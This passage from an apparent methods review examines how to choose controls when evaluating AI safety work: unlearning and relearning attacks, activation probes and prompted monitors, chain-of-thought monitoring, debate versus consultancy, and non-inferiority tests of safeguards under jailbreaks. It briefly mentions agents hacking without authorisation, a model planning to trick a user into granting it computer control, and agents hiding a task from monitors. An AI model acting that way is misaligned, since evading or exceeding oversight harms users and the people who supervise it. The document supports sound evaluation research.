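The classes describe how published methods turned out. Researchers could easily add both extremes deliberately by running every test on the original model and on one they had damaged until it wrote nonsense. A measure that gives a promising method about the same score as either of these models is not measuring unlearning.

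Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large shift could come from removing knowledge, hiding it or storing it differently. A small shift is not always a failure either. On TOFU, most methods barely changed the model, but a small change may be enough to undo a light round of fine-tuning. A method's class also depends on the model. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, but on Llama-3.1-8B it affected the target subject more than neighbouring subjects.

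### Equal forgetting, unequal recovery

Accuracy on forgotten questions is still useful for comparing methods fairly. If two unlearned models score the same on those questions, a difference in how much knowledge comes back can't be due to one having forgotten more at the start. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy before and after a recovery test for many combinations of methods, and several pairs have almost the same accuracy before the test. MCU, which the paper introduces, and the earlier CIR are both additions that aim to make forgetting last. MLP Breaking is another basic method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activations.

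| Forgotten subject | Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after recovery test | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Computer security | RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| Computer security | MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| Computer security | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| Dates of historical events | RMU + MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
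| Dates of historical events | RMU + CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |

Each pair would be tied on a benchmark that stopped at the third column. The original model scored 57.6% on computer security, so RMU's forgetting was almost entirely reversible, and adding MCU alone made little difference. Adding CIR to the combination of MLP Breaking and MCU cut the final accuracy by about 20 points. In both pairs that test CIR, the version with it also kept more general knowledge, so its advantage didn't come from damaging the model.

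Matching matters because Xiao and colleagues also rank methods by the rise in accuracy during the recovery test, and a method can reduce the rise by forgetting less at the start. On computer security, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR reduced the rise from 17.0 points to 5.7. Of that 11.3-point improvement, 5.7 points came from a higher starting accuracy (25.9% instead of 20.2%) and only 5.6 from a lower final accuracy. Someone worried about misuse cares about the final accuracy, which fell by only about half as much as the rise did.

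Xiao and colleagues included a sham of the kind that SafeLoRA lacked. MCU excludes the most prominent directions in a model's internal activity from the unlearning objective, so they also tried excluding the same number of random directions. On biology, the random version started at almost the same accuracy as MCU (21.6% against 22.8%) and ended higher (29.7% against 26.4%). The choice of directions therefore seems to matter, although a difference of about three points could easily come from the random seed.

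These tests still need a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge. Yoon et al. and Chen et al. both recommend giving that model the same recovery test as the unlearned model, because a model may learn new information during the test as well as recover what it once knew. After the test, the model unlearned using MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU scored 31.6% on questions where guessing would give about 25%. If a model pretrained without the subject also scored 31.6% after the same test, the method would have left nothing to recover.

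## Monitoring and oversight: what a monitor adds to what is already there

A monitor doesn't change the model's weights, so the obvious control is the same model with the monitor switched off. That works well for a monitor that steers or blocks, such as TRAJSAFE, because the unprotected model does a measurable amount of harm. It is a poor control for a monitor that only detects, because the arm without a monitor scores zero by definition and any system that raises an occasional flag will beat it.

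Few large developers start without safeguards. Their models already refuse many requests, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI companies have deployed further safeguards against misuse. To measure how much a new monitor adds, such a company needs a stronger comparator, one that includes these safeguards.

### Four comparators, from weak to strong

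The weakest useful comparator is random flagging at the same rate as the monitor. If a monitor flags 5% of conversations, flagging 5% at random would catch about 5% of the harmful ones. This is an inert control because it gives reviewers the same amount of work but doesn't depend on what the conversations contain. If the monitor catches more harmful conversations than random flagging does, its flags carry some information about harm, though perhaps very little.

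A keyword filter is harder to beat, and it tests whether a monitor does more than recognise vocabulary. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found signs that their own monitor, which looks for conversations that could lead to serious harm, relied on particular words. It flagged a message about picking up a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". They had already, in effect, used a keyword filter to make the task harder, by removing training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort.

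The next comparator is a general-purpose language model, prompted with a plain description of the harm and asked whether each conversation contains it. This needs no training data, but Kramár and colleagues point out that using a model as capable as the monitored one to check every exchange could double the cost. A specialised monitor should therefore be more accurate or cheaper than a prompted model.

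The monitor already in use is usually the most demanding comparator, and the most useful for deciding whether to change anything. A company can replace that monitor with a cheaper one, in which case it has to decide how much performance to give up, or keep it and add another.

### Equal false alarms and equal cost

Any monitor can catch more harm by flagging more conversations. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, such as insecure code, each paired with an acceptable answer to the same request. It measured the miss rate, which is the share of misbehaviour that a model fails to flag, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable answers that it flags. In most of the models, a lower miss rate came with a higher false alarm rate. A ranking by detection alone therefore partly reflects how readily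 each model flags answers.

Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and is considering three new monitors.

| Arrangement | Harmful conversations caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Current monitor | 60 | 99 (1%) |
| Monitor A | 80 | 495 (5%) |
| Current monitor, much lower threshold | 82 | 495 (5%) |
| Monitor B | 50 | 99 (1%) |
| Monitor C | 60 | 99 (1%) |
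| Current monitor plus B | 75 | 198 (2%) |
| Current monitor plus C | 63 | 198 (2%) |
| Current monitor, slightly lower threshold | 68 | 198 (2%) |

Monitor A seems to catch a third more harmful conversations than the current monitor, but it also raises five times as many false alarms. If the company lowers the current monitor's threshold until it raises 495 false alarms, the same number as A, the current monitor catches 82 harmful conversations and A no longer has an advantage.

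B and C are candidates for an add-on design, in which both arms keep the current monitor and one arm also gets the new one. Let *d* be the share of harm that the current monitor catches, and *q* the share of its *misses* that the new monitor catches. Together they catch

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *q*.

B catches 15 of the 40 harmful conversations that the current monitor misses, so *q* is 0.375 and the two together catch 75% of all harmful conversations. C catches only three of the 40, because it makes almost the same mistakes as the current monitor. When each is tested alone, C catches as many harmful conversations as the current monitor and B catches ten percentage points fewer, but B is a much better addition.

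Even 15 overstates B's contribution, because adding B also doubles the false alarms. If the company changed the current monitor's threshold to allow that many false alarms, that monitor alone would catch 68 harmful conversations. Compared with that, adding B catches seven more, and adding C does worse.

Cost needs the same treatment. If B costs $100 to run on these conversations, the control arm should get $100 as well, perhaps to pay a person to read the current monitor's borderline cases.

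### Probes and prompted models

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The model already computes these while it answers, so a probe adds almost no computation. A prompted language model used as a monitor has to process the whole conversation separately. The case for probes therefore depends on how their accuracy compares with that of prompted models.

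Researchers usually report that accuracy as the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A monitor gives each conversation a score, and every possible threshold produces one detection rate and one false alarm rate. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the AUROC is the area beneath it. It also has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = Pr[a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one],

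with ties counted as half. Random flagging scores 0.5 at any rate and a perfect monitor scores 1, so this measure has the weakest of the four comparators built in.

McKenzie and colleagues used synthetic conversations to train probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, then tested the probes on six other datasets. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task. The larger prompted models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did best, but the probes used about a millionth of the computation.

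McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but at a false alarm rate of 1% the prompted model caught more high-stakes conversations. At that rate the best probe caught 43% of them, and the best language model caught 55%. The AUROC averages performance over all false alarm rates, including many that no company could tolerate if each flag blocked a user. McKenzie and colleagues reply that a rate of 20% or more can be acceptable when a flag only sends the conversation to a better monitor, and their probes did much better at those rates.

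Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a more favourable conclusion about probes. They used a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Asking the model without giving it examples was a strong baseline when they didn't limit computation at run time. But with enough labelled training data, every main type of probe they tried could beat it.

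Tillman and Mossing say their baseline was probably too weak, because they put little effort into wording the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned on more data matched or slightly beat their best methods at moderation. McKenzie and colleagues' probes needed examples from the test datasets to overtake the best prompted model. They say the results differ because they had tuned their prompts extensively and their synthetic training data was less like the test data.

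Those extra examples also made the comparison less even, because the probes received them but the fine-tuned language models did not. Giving both sides the same data is a basic condition of a fair test.

When probes are compared with a prompted language model, the choice of model matters as much as the prompt. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which probes outperformed GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. The paper estimates that the first two have around eight billion parameters each, so a larger model might have outperformed the probes, as it did for McKenzie and colleagues.

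Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes and three prompted Gemini 2.5 models recognised requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes beat the smallest model, Flash Lite, and performed about as well as Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They set every monitor's threshold by the same rule, which penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. They also tried eight other prompts for the language models and found no significant improvement, so poor wording probably doesn't explain the result. Google has since deployed similar probes in Gemini.

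Probes have a mixed record when added to other monitors. Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe's score when it was very high or very low, and sent the rest of the requests to a language model. With 8% of requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

McKenzie and colleagues used a similar arrangement and averaged the probe's and the language model's scores for uncertain cases. The combination often beat either monitor alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But when the language model was the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, their strongest monitor, adding a probe saved computation without improving on its best score.

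Tillman and Mossing found that combining a probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer worked about as well as using the better of the two alone. Both signals came from the same model reading the same prompt, so they probably missed many of the same cases, as monitor C did in the invented example.

### Which part of the instruction does the work?

Tillman and Mossing improved their probes by adding a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and reading the activations after the question. This could be because the question directs the model's attention to violence, makes it form a judgement of some kind, or merely gives it more text to process before the probe reads the activations.

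David and Fomin (2026) separated these explanations with a series of controls in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They added a short text after the user's message, read the probe, and then removed the text so that it couldn't affect the model's reply. Each version of the text added one ingredient to the previous version. They trained the probe on 12 of the 13 datasets and tested it on the other, so it always faced an unfamiliar source. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, relative to adding no text.

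| Text added after the user's message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A reminder to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| A request for a decision, in ordinary prose | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify the message by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify the message by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
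| Classify the message as "A" or "B" | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the message as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Llama, the unrelated fact and the reminder didn't help, while the request to classify the message as malicious or benign added nearly four points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" did almost as well. David and Fomin conclude that the gain comes from the request to classify, and that the criterion matters little for ranking harmful messages above harmless ones. But naming the real criterion did help at a false alarm rate of 1%.

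Some results fit this explanation less well. Classifying by length made the Llama probe worse. On Qwen, where the probe was already close to its ceiling, the reminder helped slightly more than the malicious-or-benign instruction. On Gemma, adding only the fact about the ocean produced 40% of the gain from that instruction, so comparing the instruction with no added text would have overstated its effect.

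David and Fomin recommend a neutral text as the baseline because developers may already add one to stabilize a probe's readings. The classification instructions outperformed the neutral reminder in 38 of 52 comparisons on individual datasets. On one dataset, however, the reminder itself cut Llama's AUROC from 83 to 63, which inflated the instructions' average lead. The median lead on Llama was 1.8 points.

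### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this reasoning as well as the model's actions, such as the commands an agent runs on a computer. To find out what the reasoning adds, researchers can give one monitor only the actions and give an otherwise identical monitor both.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call the difference between the two monitors "uplift". They argue that efforts to keep models' reasoning readable are justified only if the uplift is real, and they want developers to publish it along with four other indicators. In their review of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five.

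In the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, AI agents acted without authorisation. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This compares the reasoning monitor with having no monitor. The case for reading the agents' reasoning also depends on whether a monitor that saw only their commands would have caught the activity.

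Another paper uses the word "uplift" with a different comparator. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from a monitor that sees only the user's prompt, and define

uplift = accuracy(prompt and reasoning) − accuracy(prompt only),

where both monitors are the best possible ones. They prove that this can't exceed √(2*I*), where *I* is the information that the reasoning carries about the behaviour of interest beyond what the prompt already reveals.

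The two definitions of uplift can give very different numbers. Suppose a monitor is right 60% of the time when it sees only the prompt and 80% when it also sees the reasoning. Uplift is then 20 points by Anwar and colleagues' definition. Suppose another monitor is right 85% of the time when it sees the prompt and the actions, and 88% when it also sees the reasoning. Uplift is then three points by Davies and Bearman's definition. The second figure is the one that matters to a developer who already monitors actions, because it measures how much accuracy improves when the monitor sees the reasoning too.

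Anwar and colleagues also assume that the behaviour of interest depends only on the prompt and the final output, as when code cheats on a test. Under that assumption, a perfect monitor of outputs would gain nothing from also reading the model's reasoning. Real monitors can benefit, because the reasoning may point to a trick they would overlook in the code. The reasoning can also reveal intentions that the output doesn't show, or give a warning before the model acts.

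The results so far suggest that seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor mainly when the model's actions look innocent. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a model planning to trick a user into granting it full control of a computer. The request for access might look routine to a monitor that couldn't see the plan. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that access to the reasoning improved detection when an agent mentioned its hidden task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its actions. The paper's main tests still use monitors that see only actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the model is doing.

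*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) compared monitors that saw different parts of a model's output. The tasks probably favour monitors that can read the reasoning. In most of them, the prompt contains a hint, such as the user's guess at the answer, and the monitor has to detect whether the model relied on it. A bare answer of "A" seldom reveals that. An agent that deletes a company's files leaves much clearer evidence in its actions, so reading the reasoning could add far less in that case.

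Wang and colleagues also varied how many times a model passes its activations through the same layers, which lets it do more computation without writing anything down. On three of their eight tasks, more passes made the actions less revealing while the reasoning stayed about as informative. The advantage of reading the reasoning can therefore grow because the comparator, reading the actions, got worse.

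The benefit of reading the reasoning can also be smaller for newer models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, substantially harder to monitor, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. An uplift measured on an older model may therefore be larger than the uplift from reading a newer model's reasoning.

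### Debate and consultancy

All these monitors look for things that a competent person could recognise as harmful. Oversight is harder when the person can't tell whether a model's answer is right. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to work even then. In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

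*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with human debaters and judges, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read, though they could show the judge short quotations from them. Each question had one right and one wrong answer.

The comparator for debate was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge received the same amount of material per round in both setups. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference.

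Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy by six points in debates and lowered it by six in consultancies. Half of the 12-point increase in debate's advantage therefore came from the comparator, consultancy, getting worse. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the right answer (74%) than when it argued for the wrong one (87%).

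Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that debate will become more valuable as models become more persuasive. That may be right, but the trend is based on two kinds of debater, humans and GPT-4, which differ in more than skill. Timing also weakened the human comparison. Data collection began in February 2023, but the team didn't develop the consultancy arm until June, and the participants changed over those months. Some of the debates are therefore closer to an external control than to a concurrent one, although the team ran partial checks for such differences.

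Consultancy serves as a worst-case version of training on human preferences. If the people who rate a model's answers can't tell true ones from false ones, the model learns to sound right whether or not it is. A consultant who deliberately argues for a false answer makes this danger explicit. The consultant argues for the false answer exactly half the time, so the judge starts with the same odds as in a debate.

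In consultancy, unlike debate, the judge hears only one side, can't compare two arguments, and never sees anyone challenged. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added two controls that remove these differences one at a time. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as debater and consultant, and used a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy look worse than necessary.

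| Arrangement | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | An argument for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | An argument for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both arguments together | 75% |
| Debate | Both arguments, with replies | 77% |

Debate's lead shrinks from nine points to two when it is compared with double consultancy. Hearing a case for each answer accounts for four of the lost points, and seeing the two cases side by side accounts for the other three. The remaining two points may not come from refutation either, because the debaters had trained to win debates, while the consultants had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. In a separate test, judges were just as accurate after one round, before either debater could reply, as after two.

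The stronger control casts doubt on the original explanation for why debate works, but debate may still be useful for training models. As Arnesen and colleagues' debaters got better at winning, judges became four points more accurate. Better consultants produced no such improvement. The debaters learned to quote more evidence, while the consultants repeated themselves.

### Is consultancy too weak?

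If consultancy misleads judges, debate can beat it without helping them. The FDA has the same concern about active controls that do harm. Checking for this requires a third condition in which judges answer without help.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

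Before any help, the judges were right 63.2% of the time in the debate arm and 61.4% in the consultancy arm. Debate's final ten-point lead therefore combines a 6.9-point improvement from debate, a 1.4-point decline from consultancy, and a 1.8-point difference that existed at the start. Among people with mainstream views, debate's lead was 15.2 points, and about half of it came from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptics, consultancy raised accuracy by five points and debate by seven. Rahman and colleagues report p = 0.2 in their text for debate's 4.7-point lead in this group, but p < 0.01 in a chart caption.

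In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate did less well when compared with the judge answering directly. It made most judges more accurate when only the debaters could read the article a question was about, but giving the judge the article helped more. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate brought little or no benefit. It helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

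Kenton and colleagues call consultancy "a weak baseline to beat", because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes such a consultant is right on only 50% of questions. Real models are usually right more often than that. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself, the consultant was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

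Rahman and colleagues' results show how much this matters. If a consultant is right with probability *r*, the judge's expected accuracy is

*r* × (accuracy when the consultant is right) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy when the consultant is wrong).

The breakdown implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was correct and 37% when it was incorrect. If the consultant is correct on half the claims, this gives an overall accuracy of roughly the 60% observed. If it is correct on 70% of them, accuracy rises to 70%, the same as debate. So a consultant that was correct on more than about 70% of the claims would have matched or beaten debate. This assumes that the consultant's mistakes are spread evenly over easy and hard claims, and that judges wouldn't trust it more after learning that it was usually right.

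In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people know that a system has a good record. They acknowledge that making half the advice right and half wrong gives researchers equal statistical power to study both. But that design can't show whether people defer too readily to a system that is usually right. In their first study, participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Showing participants arguments for both answers beforehand, much as in double consultancy, brought no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight methods with simple deference to the model, which would have scored 75% in this study.

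Open consultancy could be made an even stronger comparator. Recchia and colleagues cite Roger's (2024) argument that the consultant should also be trained to persuade the judge, as a model would be in practice. Neither they nor Kenton and colleagues did this, and both groups found open consultancy difficult to beat reliably even without that training.

The best argument for using a deliberately dishonest consultant as the comparator is that oversight matters most when the model is wrong. In Kenton and colleagues' open tests, judges agreed with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When one debater chose its own answer and an opponent argued against it, judges noticed wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers also made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got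 wrong, but those were only a quarter of the total, so the improvement barely affected the average.

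## Non-inferiority: showing that a change is not unacceptably worse

Most of the comparisons so far have tested whether a new method is better than its comparator, but often a developer only needs to know that it isn't much worse. Kramár and colleagues' probes, for example, roughly matched larger prompted models at a tiny fraction of the cost. A company that switches to such a probe wants to be sure it won't miss much more harm, even though it doesn't expect to catch more. The same question arises when a safety method should leave a model's other abilities intact, or when engineers make a model faster and hope it will still refuse harmful requests.

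When engineers make a model faster, they usually check its accuracy, which may not be enough. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each layer contains dozens of small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Using even fewer makes the model faster and takes a one-line change to the settings. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on nine models. It kept about two-thirds of the usual number of experts, a setting that earlier researchers had recommended because it preserved 98.8% of accuracy on average. This lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score on a test of general knowledge by less than one point. But under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. Anyone who claims that a change makes a model "no worse" therefore has to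 say which outcome they mean.

Researchers must also state, as a number, how large a loss would be too large, and then rule out a loss of that size. This is a non-inferiority test. Medicine has detailed rules for it, in the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The consultation on the European text closed on 31 May 2026, and the agency's page, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, still listed it as a draft in August.

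### The hypotheses and the two margins

Suppose a company's safeguard cuts the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer, from 60% to 10%. The company is considering a cheaper safeguard. Define the loss as

loss = attack success with the new safeguard − attack success with the current one.

A superiority test starts from the assumption that the new safeguard is no better. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that it is unacceptably worse, and asks for evidence against that:

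H₀: loss ≥ *M*

H₁: loss < *M*,

where *M* is the margin, fixed in advance. The company calculates a 95% confidence interval for the loss and declares the new safeguard non-inferior if the upper end is below *M*. If the true loss is exactly *M*, this rule wrongly passes the safeguard 2.5% of the time.

The first of the FDA's two margins, M1, is the entire effect that the comparator has over a placebo. A new treatment that is worse than the comparator by M1 may have no effect, so a margin larger than M1 cannot show that the treatment works. Researchers usually set M1 at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval from earlier placebo-controlled trials, because the true effect may be smaller than the estimate. If the company's earlier tests, with about 500 prompts per arm, found an effect of 50 points with an interval from 45 to 55, M1 is 45 points.

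M2 is the largest loss acceptable in practice, and it cannot exceed M1. If the company insists on keeping 90% of the effect, M2 is 10% of 45, or 4.5 points. The table applies this margin to several possible results.

| New safeguard's attack success | Prompts per arm | Loss in points (95% interval) | Compared with zero | M2 (4.5 points) | M1 (45 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100 | 2 (−6.7 to 10.7) | No significant difference | Fails | Passes |
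| 12% | 1,000 | 2 (−0.7 to 4.7) | No significant difference | Fails | Passes |
| 12% | 2,000 | 2 (0.1 to 3.9) | Worse | Passes | Passes |
| 30% | 1,000 | 20 (16.6 to 23.4) | Worse | Fails | Passes |

The company can't rule out a loss of 4.5 points with 1,000 prompts per arm, but it can with 2,000. At that size the interval also excludes zero, so the new safeguard is both measurably worse and non-inferior. These findings are compatible because the test only shows that the loss is smaller than 4.5 points. The FDA includes a similar case among its examples and warns that "non-inferior" doesn't mean a new drug is as effective as the old one.

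The safeguard that lets through 30% of attacks passes against M1 because it prevents some harm, but it provides 40% less benefit than the current safeguard.

Passing with 2,000 prompts also depends partly on luck. If the true rates are 10% and 12%, a test needs about 2,450 prompts per arm to have an 80% chance of passing. If the two safeguards are equally good, about 700 per arm are enough.

In a real example from the FDA, streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points in pooled trials, with a lower bound of 2.1. A new drug, reteplase, had to preserve at least half of that lower bound, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out a loss of that size, and the FDA approved reteplase.

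### What the test implies about no safeguard at all

Nobody in the invented example tested the cheaper safeguard against the undefended model, but the company can still estimate how that comparison would turn out. The current safeguard removes at least 45 points of harm and the new one loses at most 3.9 of them, so the new one removes at least 41. Combining two worst cases in this way is cautious. It amounts to adding the standard error of the old tests to that of the new one:

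SE(old) + SE(new), instead of √(SE(old)² + SE(new)²).

The second formula is part of the synthesis method, which gives a lower bound of about 42.6 points here. The European Medicines Agency will consider this method but wants a larger safety allowance with it, because the method has no built-in protection if the old results no longer apply.

Tests on models can often use fewer prompts than these calculations suggest. Both safeguards can face the same prompts, and prompts on which they agree add nothing to the uncertainty about the difference. If *b* attacks succeed only against the new safeguard and *c* only against the current one, out of *n* prompts, the standard error of the loss is

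√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacks, 80 get past both safeguards, 40 get past only the new one and 20 get past only the old one. The rates are still 12% and 10%, but the interval shrinks to between 0.5 and 3.5 points, and the new safeguard passes with half as many prompts. The gain depends on how often the two safeguards fail on the same attacks.

### Why "no significant difference" proves nothing

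In the first row of the table, a test with 100 prompts per arm finds no significant difference, but the result is also compatible with a loss of more than ten points. A test this small would miss a safeguard that let through twice as many attacks as the current one about half the time. If a developer treats "no significant difference" as proof of safety, then the smaller the test, the more likely a new safeguard is to pass.

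The problem appears in Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' test of Qwen3-30B, which normally uses 8 experts per token. They gave the model 472 harmful requests without a jailbreak and had two automatic judges label its answers.

| Experts used | Harmful answers, first judge | Change, first judge | Change, second judge | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27% | | | 92.7% |
| 8 (rerun) | 1.27% | 0.00 | −0.21 | |
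| 6 | 1.27% | 0.00 | −0.42 | 92.0% |
| 4 | 2.54% | +1.27 | +1.48 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 31.57% | +30.30 | +1.48 | 3.1% |

With 4 experts, the number of harmful answers doubled from 6 to 12, and attack success rose by 1.27 percentage points (95% interval 0.00 to 2.54). This increase is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.109). If the true effect is about this size, a test would need roughly 1,000 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

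The rerun helps show how much of this could be noise. Even with randomness in the choice of words turned off, graphics processors don't reproduce a calculation exactly when they handle requests in a different order. When the unchanged model was rerun, one answer became harmful and one became harmless. With 4 experts, eight became harmful and two became harmless, which is more changes than the rerun produced. This is only a weak reason to suspect a real effect, because unchanged models can also shift when rerun. Over 84 reruns of seven unchanged models, the net change reached 2.75 points in one case, and a rerun of Qwen3-30B itself moved by 1.48 points under one jailbreak.

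The arm with 2 experts is there to check whether the test would have detected serious damage. By the first judge's labels it did, with a rise of 30 points. But that judge was a version of Llama Guard, which had also rated meaningless single letters as unsafe in the SafeLoRA study. Of the 147 answers that became "harmful", 67 were mostly repetition, and the model could hardly do school maths any more. The second judge found a rise of only 1.48 points, the same as with 4 experts.

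This arm shows that the first judge reacts to a broken model, but not that the test could detect a model that writes normally and refuses less often, which is what a developer would worry about with 4 experts. A helpful-only model would be a better check.

The result also depends on the type of request. Under two jailbreaks, using 4 experts instead of 8 made Qwen3-30B *less* likely to give harmful answers, by 6.8 and 3.4 points.

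Whether the same data pass a non-inferiority test can depend on the margin. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a margin of three points. The interval for 4 experts ends at 2.54, so the faster model passes. But for a model that starts at 1.27%, a rise of three points would more than triple the number of harmful answers. If the developer would accept at most 50% more harmful answers, the margin is about 0.6 points, and the same result fails.

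### Equivalence

A non-inferiority test checks only whether a treatment is unacceptably worse. An equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie between −*M* and +*M*, so a treatment that is much better also fails. Medical researchers use equivalence tests mainly for copies of existing biological drugs, because a copy's effect should be neither weaker nor stronger than the original's.

For a safeguard, a better result is normally welcome. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran Moonlight-16B with 4 experts instead of 6, its attack success under one jailbreak fell by 5.3 points, with an interval for the change from −8.1 to −2.5. With a margin of three points, the reduced model is non-inferior because the whole interval is below +3, but it is not equivalent because the interval extends well below −3.

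Unlearning in the strict sense requires an equivalence test, because overshooting the retrained model is also a failure. TOFU treats finding no significant difference as success, so a model can pass because the test is too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test would require researchers to show that any difference is small.

### When a test can't tell good from bad

Two safeguards can also score alike because the test cannot tell them apart. The ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one is called assay sensitivity. A significant difference in a superiority test proves that the test has assay sensitivity, but a finding of non-inferiority does not. American drug regulations have stated since 1985 that two drugs may look similar because both worked or because neither did.

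The FDA notes that well-run trials of treatments for depression, anxiety and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack also found no effect, although the other trials all favoured it. If an established drug doesn't reliably beat a placebo, a new drug matching it in one trial is weak evidence that the new drug works.

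The equivalent for AI is a saturated test. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a jailbreak that dictates the opening words of the answer. The model gave one harmful answer to 472 requests whether it used its usual 4 experts, 3 or 2, and no label changed in any arm. The jailbreak didn't work on this model, so the matching results don't establish equivalence. On plain requests, cutting the experts to 2 raised attack success from 1.7% to 5.1%, according to the first judge.

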